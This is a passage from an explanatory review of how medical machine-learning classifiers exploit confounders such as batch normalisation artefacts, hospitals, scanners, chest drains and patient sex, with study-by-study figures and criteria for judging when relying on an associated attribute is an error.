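The second error arose when Poore's group normalised the counts with Voom-SNM, which was meant to remove batch effects. Its effect is clearest for microbes that were almost never found, such as *Hepandensovirus*, fragments of which appeared in only one of the 17,625 samples. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A single threshold could therefore pick out 90 per cent of these adrenal cancers with few false alarms.

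Gihawi and colleagues do not know exactly where the procedure went wrong. A simplified example shows one way that zeros can acquire a label:

1. Laboratory A measures a microbe in 100 samples. It gets 0 in 90 of them and 10 in the other ten, perhaps because of contamination, so its average is 1. Laboratory B gets 0 in all of its 100 samples.
2. The program treats the difference in averages as a batch effect. To give both laboratories the overall average of 0.5, it subtracts 0.5 from every value from A and adds 0.5 to every value from B.
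3. The 90 zeros from A are now −0.5, and the 100 zeros from B are now +0.5.
4. If A handled mostly kidney cancers and B mostly lung cancers, a value of −0.5 now indicates kidney cancer.

The program has made the averages equal, as intended, but it has also given identical samples different values. This can happen even if the program has no access to patients' diagnoses. A classifier that uses thresholds can exploit a difference of any size. For example, no head and neck sample contained any *Mulikevirus*, yet 56 of the 70 normal samples received one of two values, 3.07584214 or 3.07585718, and nearly all of the 693 tumours received higher ones.

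Gihawi and colleagues then tested how well the classifiers could perform with such values alone. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, so the original data contained nothing to learn. They replaced the zeros with the published normalised values and ran the original group's code. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity was 94 per cent and the median specificity was 90 per cent. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers were at least as accurate as the published ones.

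The original group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). It pointed out that it had never given Voom-SNM the cancer types. It also trained classifiers within each of seven sequencing centres, once on the original counts and once on the normalised ones, and the two versions had equivalent AUCs. A newer correction method gave similar results.

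This shows that the original counts differed between cancers even within one centre, but it does not rule out that the normalisation added a false signal. In the example above, the correction shifts every value from laboratory A by the same amount, so a comparison within A would miss the marker it created in the combined data. Tumours sent to the same centre could also have come from different hospitals or been run at different times.

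Sepich-Poore and colleagues also reported that only about 1 per cent of the genomes in their database contained human DNA, and that removing every affected group of microbes made little difference to the classifiers. They attributed the critics' much lower counts mainly to a newer, more complete human reference genome that was not available for the original study. That reasonably excuses missing the human fragments in 2020, but the fragments were still not microbial. Their strongest point is that some differences between cancers remained when they used the critics' pipeline. Cancers may therefore differ somewhat in their traces of microbes, even though the near-perfect scores do not hold up.

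*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in 2024. By the time of the critique, more than a dozen studies had reused the paper's data. One predicted breast cancer survival partly from *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives around hot vents in the deep sea. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome*, published in 2026, notes that the group behind the 2020 paper later used some of the same methods to study fungi in tumours, although the group maintains that it has dealt with the criticisms.

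### Where the marks came from

The autism study is the only one in which the suspected mark was clearly present in the samples themselves. In the ovarian and longevity studies it probably arose during measurement, and in the microbiome study the analysis created it. How to check each result depends on where the mark came from.

| Finding | Suspected shortcut | Origin | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
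| Ovarian cancer test | order and conditions of the machine runs | measurement | run the samples again in random order |
| Longevity signature | differences between arrays | measurement | test everyone on the same array |
| Autism classifier | ancestry | participants' DNA | recruit cases and controls of the same ancestry |
| Cancer microbiome | values added by normalisation | analysis | go back to the original counts |

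Artefacts created by the analysis are the easiest to check for, provided that the researchers have published the original data. They are also the least likely to help with a new patient. Poore's group normalised its whole dataset together, so the held-out samples carried the same artificial values as the training samples. A later sample would not have gone through that normalisation.

### Donors and batches in single-cell data

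Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in thousands of individual cells from each person. Randomly splitting these cells between training and test sets therefore causes the same leakage as splitting one patient's X-rays between them. Cells from one donor also often share a batch.

*Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compares simple linear methods with foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from many cells before being adapted to a particular task. The simple methods matched or came close to the best results, and outperformed the foundation models on species and cell types absent from the training data.

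Their first normalisation step ranks each cell's genes from least to most active and converts the ranks to a standard scale. Because this calculation uses no other cells, it cannot add a batch-wide shift like the one in the example above, but it can leave in place a batch effect already present in the original measurements.

The way Souza and Mehta split the data also affected which shortcuts were possible. They cross-validated within each donor to test whether a classifier could tell infected cells from healthy ones in COVID-19. The classifier could not succeed by recognising the donor, because all the cells in a test came from the same person, but its score does not show how well it would work on someone new. To test whether models could recognise cell types in a human atlas, they split the cells of each tissue at random, so cells from one donor could be in both the training and test sets.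 Their tests across species avoided this overlap by training on cells from one species and testing on cells from another. They did not measure how much any of the models relied on donor or batch, which would require a balanced test.

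## Hospitals, scanners and treatment marks in medical images

Medical images also carry signs of where and how they were made, some of them visible. Radiographers put a letter L or R beside the patient to mark the side, and the style of the letter differs between hospitals. If a patient has already had treatment, a tube or wire may appear in the image. A classifier that receives the whole image also receives these marks.

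Most of the studies below used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect small patterns in an image and combine them, layer by layer, into larger ones. Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs and adapt it to the medical task.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0 per cent from the Indiana University network. They trained one CNN on Mount Sinai images, one on NIH images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUCs.

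| Training data | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The CNN trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images from the two hospitals. Yet it was hardly better at Mount Sinai than the CNN trained only there, and slightly worse at the NIH than the CNN trained only there. The mammography study showed the same AUC paradox. About 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of those without. So if each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without, roughly 73 per cent of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia and an NIH image without it. The CNN must have ranked nearly all of these correctly. A rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital's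 pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

Another CNN correctly identified the hospital for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images. The side markers helped, but many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by assembling five datasets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and it was equally common in men and women. Both hospitals had the same rate in one dataset. In the other four, the hospitals' rates were either 9 and 1 per cent or 9.9 and 0.1 per cent, and each hospital had the higher rate in two of them. With equal rates, the CNN did about as well on images from Indiana as on its own test set. A roughly tenfold difference raised its score on its own test set but not on the Indiana images.

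The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. The CNNs trained at a single hospital had no statistically significant drop in performance in Indiana, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a real drop.

The institutions also labelled their images differently. People read the reports in Indiana, while software extracted the diagnoses at the other two. Some of the drop in performance between hospitals may therefore come from inconsistent labels.

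### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

A confounder can also arise from how staff handle individual patients. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained CNNs on 17,587 hip X-rays. Besides fractures, they tried to predict 5 patient traits and 14 details of the hospital's procedure, and the images contained information about all of them. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority. Doctors are presumably more likely to mark a request as a priority when they suspect a fracture, so the images contained some information about the doctor's suspicion.

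The CNN detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When the researchers matched people with and without fractures on their traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the groups on the hospital's procedure, it fell to 0.52, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58. The confounders therefore explained almost all of the CNN's performance. It had learned very little about hip fractures themselves, although a CNN may still be able to learn to detect them.

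### Two scanners of the same model

Even two machines of the same make and model can differ enough to create a shortcut. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. They used it to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. One of their two devices had 4 broken sensors out of 256 and a membrane that scattered more of the signal. In images from the other device, the skin appeared about 1.6 millimetres deeper.

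They trained CNNs on sets of 96 samples, half healthy and half diseased, with half from each device. Only the association between device and disease varied. The table's first column gives the share of diseased training samples from device 2, which was also the share of healthy training samples from device 1.

| Association in training | AUC, same association | AUC, balanced test | AUC, inverted test |
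|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (none) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 62.5% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 87.5% | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

As the association grew stronger, a developer would have seen a better score, but the score on the balanced test got worse. With a complete association, the CNN was only detecting the device. The confidence intervals at the weaker levels extend about 0.1 either side, so the small differences in the second row could be due to chance.

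Performance fell less when most of the diseased samples came from device 1 instead. Even with a complete association in that direction, the AUC on the balanced test was still 0.61, so the drop does not depend only on how strong the association is.

Bender and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer, a newer type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image. The transformer was no more resistant. With a complete association, its sensitivity differed by 100 percentage points between the two devices.

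### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of external testing

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams published detectors trained on data in which an image's source fully predicted its diagnosis. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the teams took them from an online collection that included many figures cropped from scientific papers. They took images of uninfected people from other sources.

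DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. They drew COVID-19 images from the online collection of 408 and the rest from the NIH's 112,120 images, then trained a CNN of a type that the published detectors had used. It did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance, presumably half of the AUC above 0.5, on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

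A CNN trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from the same dataset and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish data had seemed less prone to confounding because the infected and uninfected patients came from one region and one research team had published both sets of images. But the uninfected patients all came from one hospital and the infected ones from several, and the two groups' images dated from different periods.

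DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the losses. Simpler networks generalised no better, so the size of the CNN did not explain them. Some infected people have normal-looking lungs, which could have made the Spanish cases harder to detect, but the loss persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

They also produced saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the side markers, the image edges or the diaphragm. In one pair of images, swapping the side markers multiplied the CNN's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect only about 4 times in 1,000.

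The images also contained real signs of the disease that a classifier could learn. The researchers trained a different kind of network to make images of uninfected people resemble those of infected people. This network made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

Even the performance that remained in Spain may have depended partly on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Beam direction can be associated with illness in many places, because staff often have to X-ray very sick patients from the front. Patient positioning also differed between infected and uninfected people in a similar way in both datasets. The researchers concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' total performance.

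Later work supports their suspicion about how teams assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", networks that each test for one property of an image. Sharpness and contrast distinguished infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early open dataset that computer scientists had put together, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, the source of DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 images. The two results are compatible because DeGrave's team had paired the BIMCV patients with uninfected people from a different collection. Each detective tests for only one property, so a negative result does not rule out other shortcuts.

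### Chest drains and ECG wires

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on drains will detect many patients who have already been treated, but it will be least reliable for those who still need a diagnosis.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that this shortcut can also make a classifier work better for one sex than for the other. Earlier studies had reported that chest X-ray classifiers differed in accuracy between men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each, and the difference was unexplained. One theory was that breast tissue obscured the lungs. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this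 by cutting off the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. Pneumothorax classifiers also did better for men in the NIH images but better for women in CheXpert, a large Stanford collection, and anatomy could hardly explain that reversal.

Chest drains could explain the classifier's performance gap between men and women. Olesen and colleagues used images that people had labelled for visible drains. Their classifier consistently gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with a drain, in both sexes and both datasets, whether or not the patient had the condition. In the NIH data, 49.5 per cent of men with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8 per cent of women, so the men's cases were easier to recognise by this shortcut. In CheXpert, about half of the patients of each sex with a pneumothorax had a drain, but so did 23.0 per cent of the men without one and only 14.7 per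 cent of the women without one. A rule based only on the drain would have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women in CheXpert, a gap in the same direction as the classifier's.

The researchers then balanced the CheXpert test set so that drains were equally common in men and women. The gap between the sexes was statistically significant before balancing but not afterwards. They may have missed a smaller gap, because they had drain labels for only 972 CheXpert images. Adding more women to the training data would not have removed the cause, which was the difference in how often men and women had drains.

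For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, the suspected shortcut was the wires of an electrocardiogram (ECG), which monitors the heart. The researchers grouped images that the classifier represented in similar ways and compared the groups where it performed best and worst. Among patients without atelectasis, ECG wires appeared in 95 per cent of images sampled from the worst group and 10 per cent from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50 per cent from the worst group and 99 per cent from the best. We would expect this pattern if the classifier used wires as a sign of disease. The evidence is less direct than for drains, because the researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled only 100 images per group and did not test the classifier on a set balanced for wires.

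### Sex, age and other traits of the patient

*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) reports how well CNNs could predict a patient's attributes from a chest X-ray. In the main dataset of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, the AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.97 for having a pacemaker, 0.91 for obesity, 0.72 for being 63 or older and 0.66 for being Black. In two much larger public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, it was 1.00 for sex and at least 0.90 for age.

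The CNNs also predicted whether a patient had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Age predicted this equally well, so the CNNs were probably inferring age from the bones. An attribute that leaves no trace of its own in an image can therefore still become a confounder if it is associated with something that does.

Next, the researchers skewed the training data so that one attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and tested the CNNs on data in which the two were unrelated. The diagnosis was heart failure in the first dataset and pneumonia in the public datasets. For comparison, they trained other CNNs on unskewed data of similar size. Skewing by sex reduced the AUC from 0.81 to 0.66 for heart failure, from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Skewing by age, body mass, race, insurance or marital status also lowered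 performance.

With sex and diagnosis matching perfectly in training, it is surprising that some skill remained. A CNN that had learned only sex would have scored 0.5, so the one with 0.66 had also picked up some signs of heart failure. (Training most of the network on a related, unskewed task first recovered much of the loss.)

Skewing the data by pacemaker was the exception and did not reduce the score, even though pacemakers were as easy to detect as sex. The experiment may have been too small to show an effect, since only 9 per cent of the patients had a pacemaker and the confidence intervals were wide.

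Even attributes that are harder to detect than this can cause harm. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) used photoacoustic images of the calf muscles of 147 people. Their CNN could tell men from women with an AUC of only 0.75. Even so, when peripheral artery disease was more common in one sex in the training data, the AUC for diagnosing it dropped by up to 0.21 on balanced test sets. Stronger imbalances also widened the gap between the sexes in how often the CNN missed the disease.

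Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, found similar problems in brain scans. They tested a CNN and a transformer on three collections of MRI scans. Both identified sex with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.94. (F1 combines the share of a group that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) For race, the scores were 0.97 to 0.99 for white people and 0.77 to 0.93 for Black people, who were far fewer. A radiologist would find it difficult or impossible to see either attribute in a brain scan.

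They then trained the networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on data in which the disease was associated with sex or race, and tested them on data with the reverse association. For sex, the networks performed clearly worse than networks trained and tested on similar mixtures of people. The drop was smaller for race, where the researchers had to use a weaker association because there were too few Black participants.

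An inverted test of this kind cannot fully separate the effect of a shortcut from the effect of having too few examples. If most of the Alzheimer's patients in training are women, the network may use sex as a shortcut, but it may also have seen too few men with the disease to learn what it looks like in them. To tell these apart, Achara and colleagues compared the brain regions that influenced the biased networks with those that influenced networks trained to recognise sex or race. The regions overlapped, but a stricter statistical check supported the overlap in only three of the six combinations of network and dataset. The study therefore provides good evidence that imbalance does harm, but weaker evidence that a shortcut causes all of that harm.

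### Cells under a microscope

Microscope images of cells grown in a laboratory also have confounders, even though they show no patient or hospital equipment. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, tried to recognise spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, from images of skin cells. They had about two million images, but the cells came from only 27 people, 12 of them with the disease. They ran 12 rounds of cross-validation, each time holding out the cells of one healthy and one affected person.

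The CNN did better than chance in 11 of the 12 rounds. In the round where it did worse than chance, both people's cells came from the same laboratory, whereas in the other rounds they came from different ones. The CNN may therefore have learned to tell the laboratories apart. But this is only one round, and the researchers acknowledge that these two people's cells may have been unusual.

Their second case compared nerve cells with and without a mutation that causes ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The cells were otherwise genetically identical, which ruled out sex, ancestry and every other inherited difference as confounders. A CNN distinguished the two groups well, but a simple model given only the number of cells in each image did about as well. Saliency maps showed that the CNN relied on the empty spaces between cells to identify cells without the mutation.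 The CNN's score alone could have been mistaken for evidence of a new visible sign of ALS.

### Predicting mutations from tumour slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tumour, stained to make the cells visible. Some cancer drugs work only against tumours with particular mutations or proteins, known as biomarkers, and finding these usually requires a separate laboratory test. Developers have therefore trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of the stained slices.

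Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* that these networks mostly recognise features that accompany the biomarker, such as grade, the pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks. They used data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, and tested the networks within groups of patients with the same grade or the same status for a related biomarker.

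The team's replies to reviewers, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, give some of the figures. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting TP53 mutations was 0.84 across all grades, but only about 0.73 when the team trained and tested within single grades. Smaller training sets could explain part of that drop, but not the one in endometrial cancer, where the AUC for TP53 was 0.83 on all tumours and 0.77 on the high-grade ones alone. The drops in breast cancer persisted when the team analysed only white patients, so differences in race were not the cause.

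Performance fell further on a second collection of endometrial cancers. Among high-grade tumours, one TP53 classifier had an AUC of 0.70 in the original collection and 0.36 in the new one. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more common in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less common in the second. That explanation seems incomplete, because a change in a mutation's frequency does not by itself alter the AUC within one grade. Some other feature probably accompanied the mutation in the first collection and its absence in the second, unless the reversal occurred by chance because there were few tumours.

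The team also compared the networks with information pathologists already record. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, deep learning was just over 80 per cent accurate on some tasks, while tumour grade alone gave around 75 per cent accuracy, so most of that accuracy was available without using the networks.

Grade is a property of the tumour, unlike a side marker or a scanner, so a network that recognises it has learned some real pathology. But that doesn't help a doctor who already knows the grade and has to choose a drug. In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair. The two are treated with different drugs, so a network that confuses them could point to the wrong treatment even if its overall score is high.

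### Do newer pathology models behave differently?

Many developers now build on foundation models trained on very large numbers of unlabelled tissue slides. The foundation model converts an image into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a small classifier on those numbers. Developers might hope that such broad training makes a model less sensitive to the practices of individual hospitals.

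Dawood and colleagues repeated their analysis with TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports, and found the same drops in performance within groups. Training a network to predict all the biomarkers together did not prevent the drops either. On the second collection of endometrial cancers, the jointly trained network had an AUC for TP53 of 0.74 overall and 0.60 among high-grade tumours.

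In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) compared 20 foundation models that work on small square sections of a slide, called tiles. Their main dataset, Camelyon, contained 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue from several medical centres. To see what information each model kept, they classified every tile by a vote among the tiles that the model represented most similarly. The balanced accuracy of this vote was 0.93 to 0.99 for distinguishing tumour from normal tissue and 0.91 to 1.00 for identifying the medical centre.

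A classifier can therefore use both the intended signal and the confounder from every model's representation. PathoROB, a recent public benchmark, uses a "robustness index" to measure which of the two shapes the representation more. For each tile, it takes a fixed number of nearest neighbours and counts those with the same tissue type from a different centre and those with a different tissue type from the same centre. A model scores well if the first kind is more common.

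Grisi and colleagues point out that most of a tile's nearest neighbours share both its tissue type and its centre, and the index ignores these. On Camelyon, only 10 to 46 per cent of tiles, depending on the model, had any neighbours that counted. Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outwards from each tile until it has found five neighbours with the same tissue type from other centres and five with a different tissue type from the same centre. It then compares the average distances to the two groups. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the same-tissue group is closer and negative if the same-centre group is closer.

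The median on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and 7 of the 20 models had negative medians. In the best model, Virchow2, 12.9 per cent of tiles were closer to the wrong tissue from the same centre, compared with 99.3 per cent in the worst, Hibou-L. Hibou-L nevertheless distinguished tumour from normal tissue with an accuracy of 0.97, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the difference. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the older index, so its gaps matter less for choosing a model than for finding the tiles on which that model is vulnerable.

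Results depended on the dataset. On two other datasets, only one median in 40 was negative, but the most vulnerable tenth of tiles had a negative average for every model. Models with higher medians also tended to lose less diagnostic performance when the researchers trained simple classifiers on confounded data.

Newer versions of the same model were not consistently better. The median rose from 0.16 for Virchow to 0.20 for Virchow2, and from −0.03 for UNI to 0.04 for UNI2-h, but barely changed between Phikon (−0.20) and Phikon-v2 (−0.21). For comparison, Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs. It was slightly worse than the pathology models at recognising tumours, but its median of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models.

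## When relying on an associated attribute is an error

A pneumonia detector that only recognises the hospital is plainly faulty. Reliance on sex, age or tumour grade is harder to judge, because these attributes have real links to disease. Classifiers can detect such attributes in most kinds of medical data. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients and predicted sex with an average AUC of 0.83 across 25 organs. The averages were 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. Treating every classifier that can detect an associated attribute as faulty would therefore rule out nearly all of them.

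Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers object to some correlations and not others. In 44 per cent of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would not generalise to new data; in 36 per cent, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 28 per cent, that it was harmful; and in 18 per cent, that a human would not use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4 per cent used the usual statistical definition of a spurious correlation as one that is not causal.

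The comparison with humans is a poor guide in medicine, since a useful new marker may be something that no doctor would have looked for. The other objections suggest three criteria. Reliance on an attribute is an error if:

1. its association with the disease will not hold where the model is used;
2. it is not on the causal path of interest, which in diagnosis usually runs from the disease to its effects on the body;
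3. using it is unfair, or adds nothing to what the clinician already knows.

Applying the causal criterion requires human knowledge, because the data alone rarely show why a feature and a disease occur together. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, distinguish three cases: the feature may cause the disease, as a genetic mutation can; the disease may cause the feature, such as a change in anatomy; or something else may cause both. A classifier can use all three kinds of association equally well and is not designed to tell them apart.

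The criteria often disagree, as these examples show.

| Attribute and diagnosis | Does the association hold elsewhere? | Is it an effect of the disease? | Does it help the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lung, pneumonia | mostly | yes | yes |
| Hospital, pneumonia | no | no | no |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | wherever drains are the usual treatment | only through a doctor's decision | no, the patient already has a diagnosis |
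| Patient's sex, lupus | broadly | no | no, the doctor already knows it |

A collapsed-lung detector that relied on chest drains could pass an external test at any hospital that also uses drains to treat the condition, even though it performs poorly on untreated patients.

### A disease that is more common in one sex

Lupus, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, affects about nine women for every man. Suppose a clinic tests equal numbers of people with and without such a disease. Women make up 90 per cent of the cases and, because the clinic recruited its controls fairly, 50 per cent of the controls. As in the earlier example, a blood marker is positive in 80 per cent of cases and 20 per cent of controls.

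Being a woman now multiplies the odds of disease by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and being a man multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). The marker still multiplies or divides the odds by 4.

| Patient | Odds of disease | Probability | Probability from the marker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, positive marker | 7.2 to 1 | 88% | 80% |
| Man, positive marker | 0.8 to 1 | 44% | 80% |
| Woman, negative marker | 0.45 to 1 | 31% | 20% |
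| Man, negative marker | 0.05 to 1 | 5% | 20% |

Using sex raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.86, and this gain would hold for new patients because the disease really is more common in women. On a balanced test, the AUC would fall back to 0.80. That drop would show that the classifier used sex, but not that using it was an error.

If the classifier labels people as ill when their probability of disease is above 50 per cent, it labels every man healthy, including those with positive markers. Accuracy rises only from 80 to 81 per cent, and every man with the disease goes undiagnosed. The clinic could avoid this by lowering the threshold to 40 per cent, which would make the classifier's decisions identical to those based on the marker alone.

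Sex also doesn't measure the state of this patient's tissue, so it raises the probability equally for a healthy woman and an ill one with the same marker result. A doctor who doesn't realise that the classifier has already used sex may count it twice. For a man with a positive marker, that would reduce the odds from 0.8 to 0.16, and the probability from 44 to 14 per cent.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that where sex is a direct causal factor, as in breast cancer, developers should match a model's reliance on sex to the true causal effect rather than remove it entirely. A skewed sample makes this difficult. In the fairly recruited sample, the odds for a woman are 9 times those for a man with the same marker result. If 90 per cent of the controls had been men, the odds for a woman would have been 81 times those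 for a man. A real sex difference therefore does not justify whatever weight a classifier gives to sex.

### Lupus and the X chromosome

The women-only lupus study, *Machine learning reveals X chromosome transcriptional signatures that classify systemic lupus erythematosus*, used public data on gene activity in blood cells. It excluded men, patients whose disease was flaring up, and ancestry groups with too few people, which left 132 women with lupus and 96 without it. For each cell type, the researchers added up the gene activity across each woman's cells, so that each woman counted as one sample.

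In a dataset of both sexes, a classifier given genes from the X chromosome could have used XIST to recognise women, who make up most lupus patients. If the dataset includes only women, sex does not vary, so it cannot be associated with the diagnosis. XIST could still help the classifier if its activity differed between ill and healthy women, but it would not be indicating sex.

The researchers compared classifiers trained on 1,889 X-chromosome genes with classifiers trained on 1,883 genes with known links to lupus from anywhere in the genome. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than chance. In two kinds of T cell, CD4 and CD8, the X-chromosome classifiers did about as well as the others, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.55 to 0.73 and 0.49 to 0.70. In one kind of monocyte, another immune cell, they did clearly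 worse, scoring 0.60 against 0.90.

Restricting the study to women did not remove other confounders. Of the 94 Asian women, 70 had lupus, compared with 62 of the 134 European women. Calling every Asian woman a case and every European woman a control would have been right 62 per cent of the time, with a coefficient of 0.28. The researchers kept the mix of ancestry and diagnosis the same in the training and test sets, which preserved this association. Ancestry predicts diagnosis too weakly to explain the results alone, but it may have contributed.

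Treatment is another possible explanation, since only the patients would have been taking drugs for lupus. The dataset had no detailed medication records. The researchers checked whether the selected genes rose and fell with genes known to respond to steroids. They found no significant correlation, which makes steroids a less likely explanation but does not rule out other drugs.

They also tested the classifiers on a second dataset. Performance fell for most cell types but held up for CD8 cells in adults, with an interval of 0.52 to 0.72. There were only 12 adults, 7 of them patients, so this interval probably reflects variation between repeated versions of the classifier and understates the uncertainty. The classifiers did worse in children.

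Whether the result satisfies the causal criterion depends on how it is used. The researchers wanted to know whether faulty silencing of the second X chromosome helps explain why lupus is more common in women. The classifiers selected more genes that can stay active on the silenced X than expected, but the researchers acknowledge that inflammation could also make some of these genes more active. That would matter a great deal for the theory about the X chromosome, but not much for a blood test, because inflammation is part of the disease.

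### Fragment length in an Alzheimer's blood test

A classifier is harder to judge when nobody knows why the attribute it uses is associated with the disease. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to biology, built the model Pleiades from human DNA and methylation data and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. The patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

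Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, then investigated how the classifier reached its decisions. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components. Nine components accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

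To test the idea, the team trained a logistic regression on fragment length alone. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome and kept 11 of the 2,478 features. The model's AUC on a second cohort of 25 people was 0.78 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.95). Similar models based on methylation and on the cells that the DNA came from had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. A model combining all three kinds of feature had an AUC of 0.84. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so 25 people are too few to show that fragment length generalises better than methylation.

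Fragment length is a plausible sign of disease. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between them, so many fragments are about 167 bases long. Dying cells in an ill person might leave fragments of different lengths. But fragment length also depends on how a laboratory handles the blood. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found that it varied between seven extraction kits. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were longer in archived samples than in those processed immediately, probably because blood cells had burst in the archived samples and released longer DNA. *Impact of Long-Term Plasma Storage on Cell-Free DNA Epigenetic Biomarker Studies* also reports that contamination with DNA from cells was higher after longer storage.

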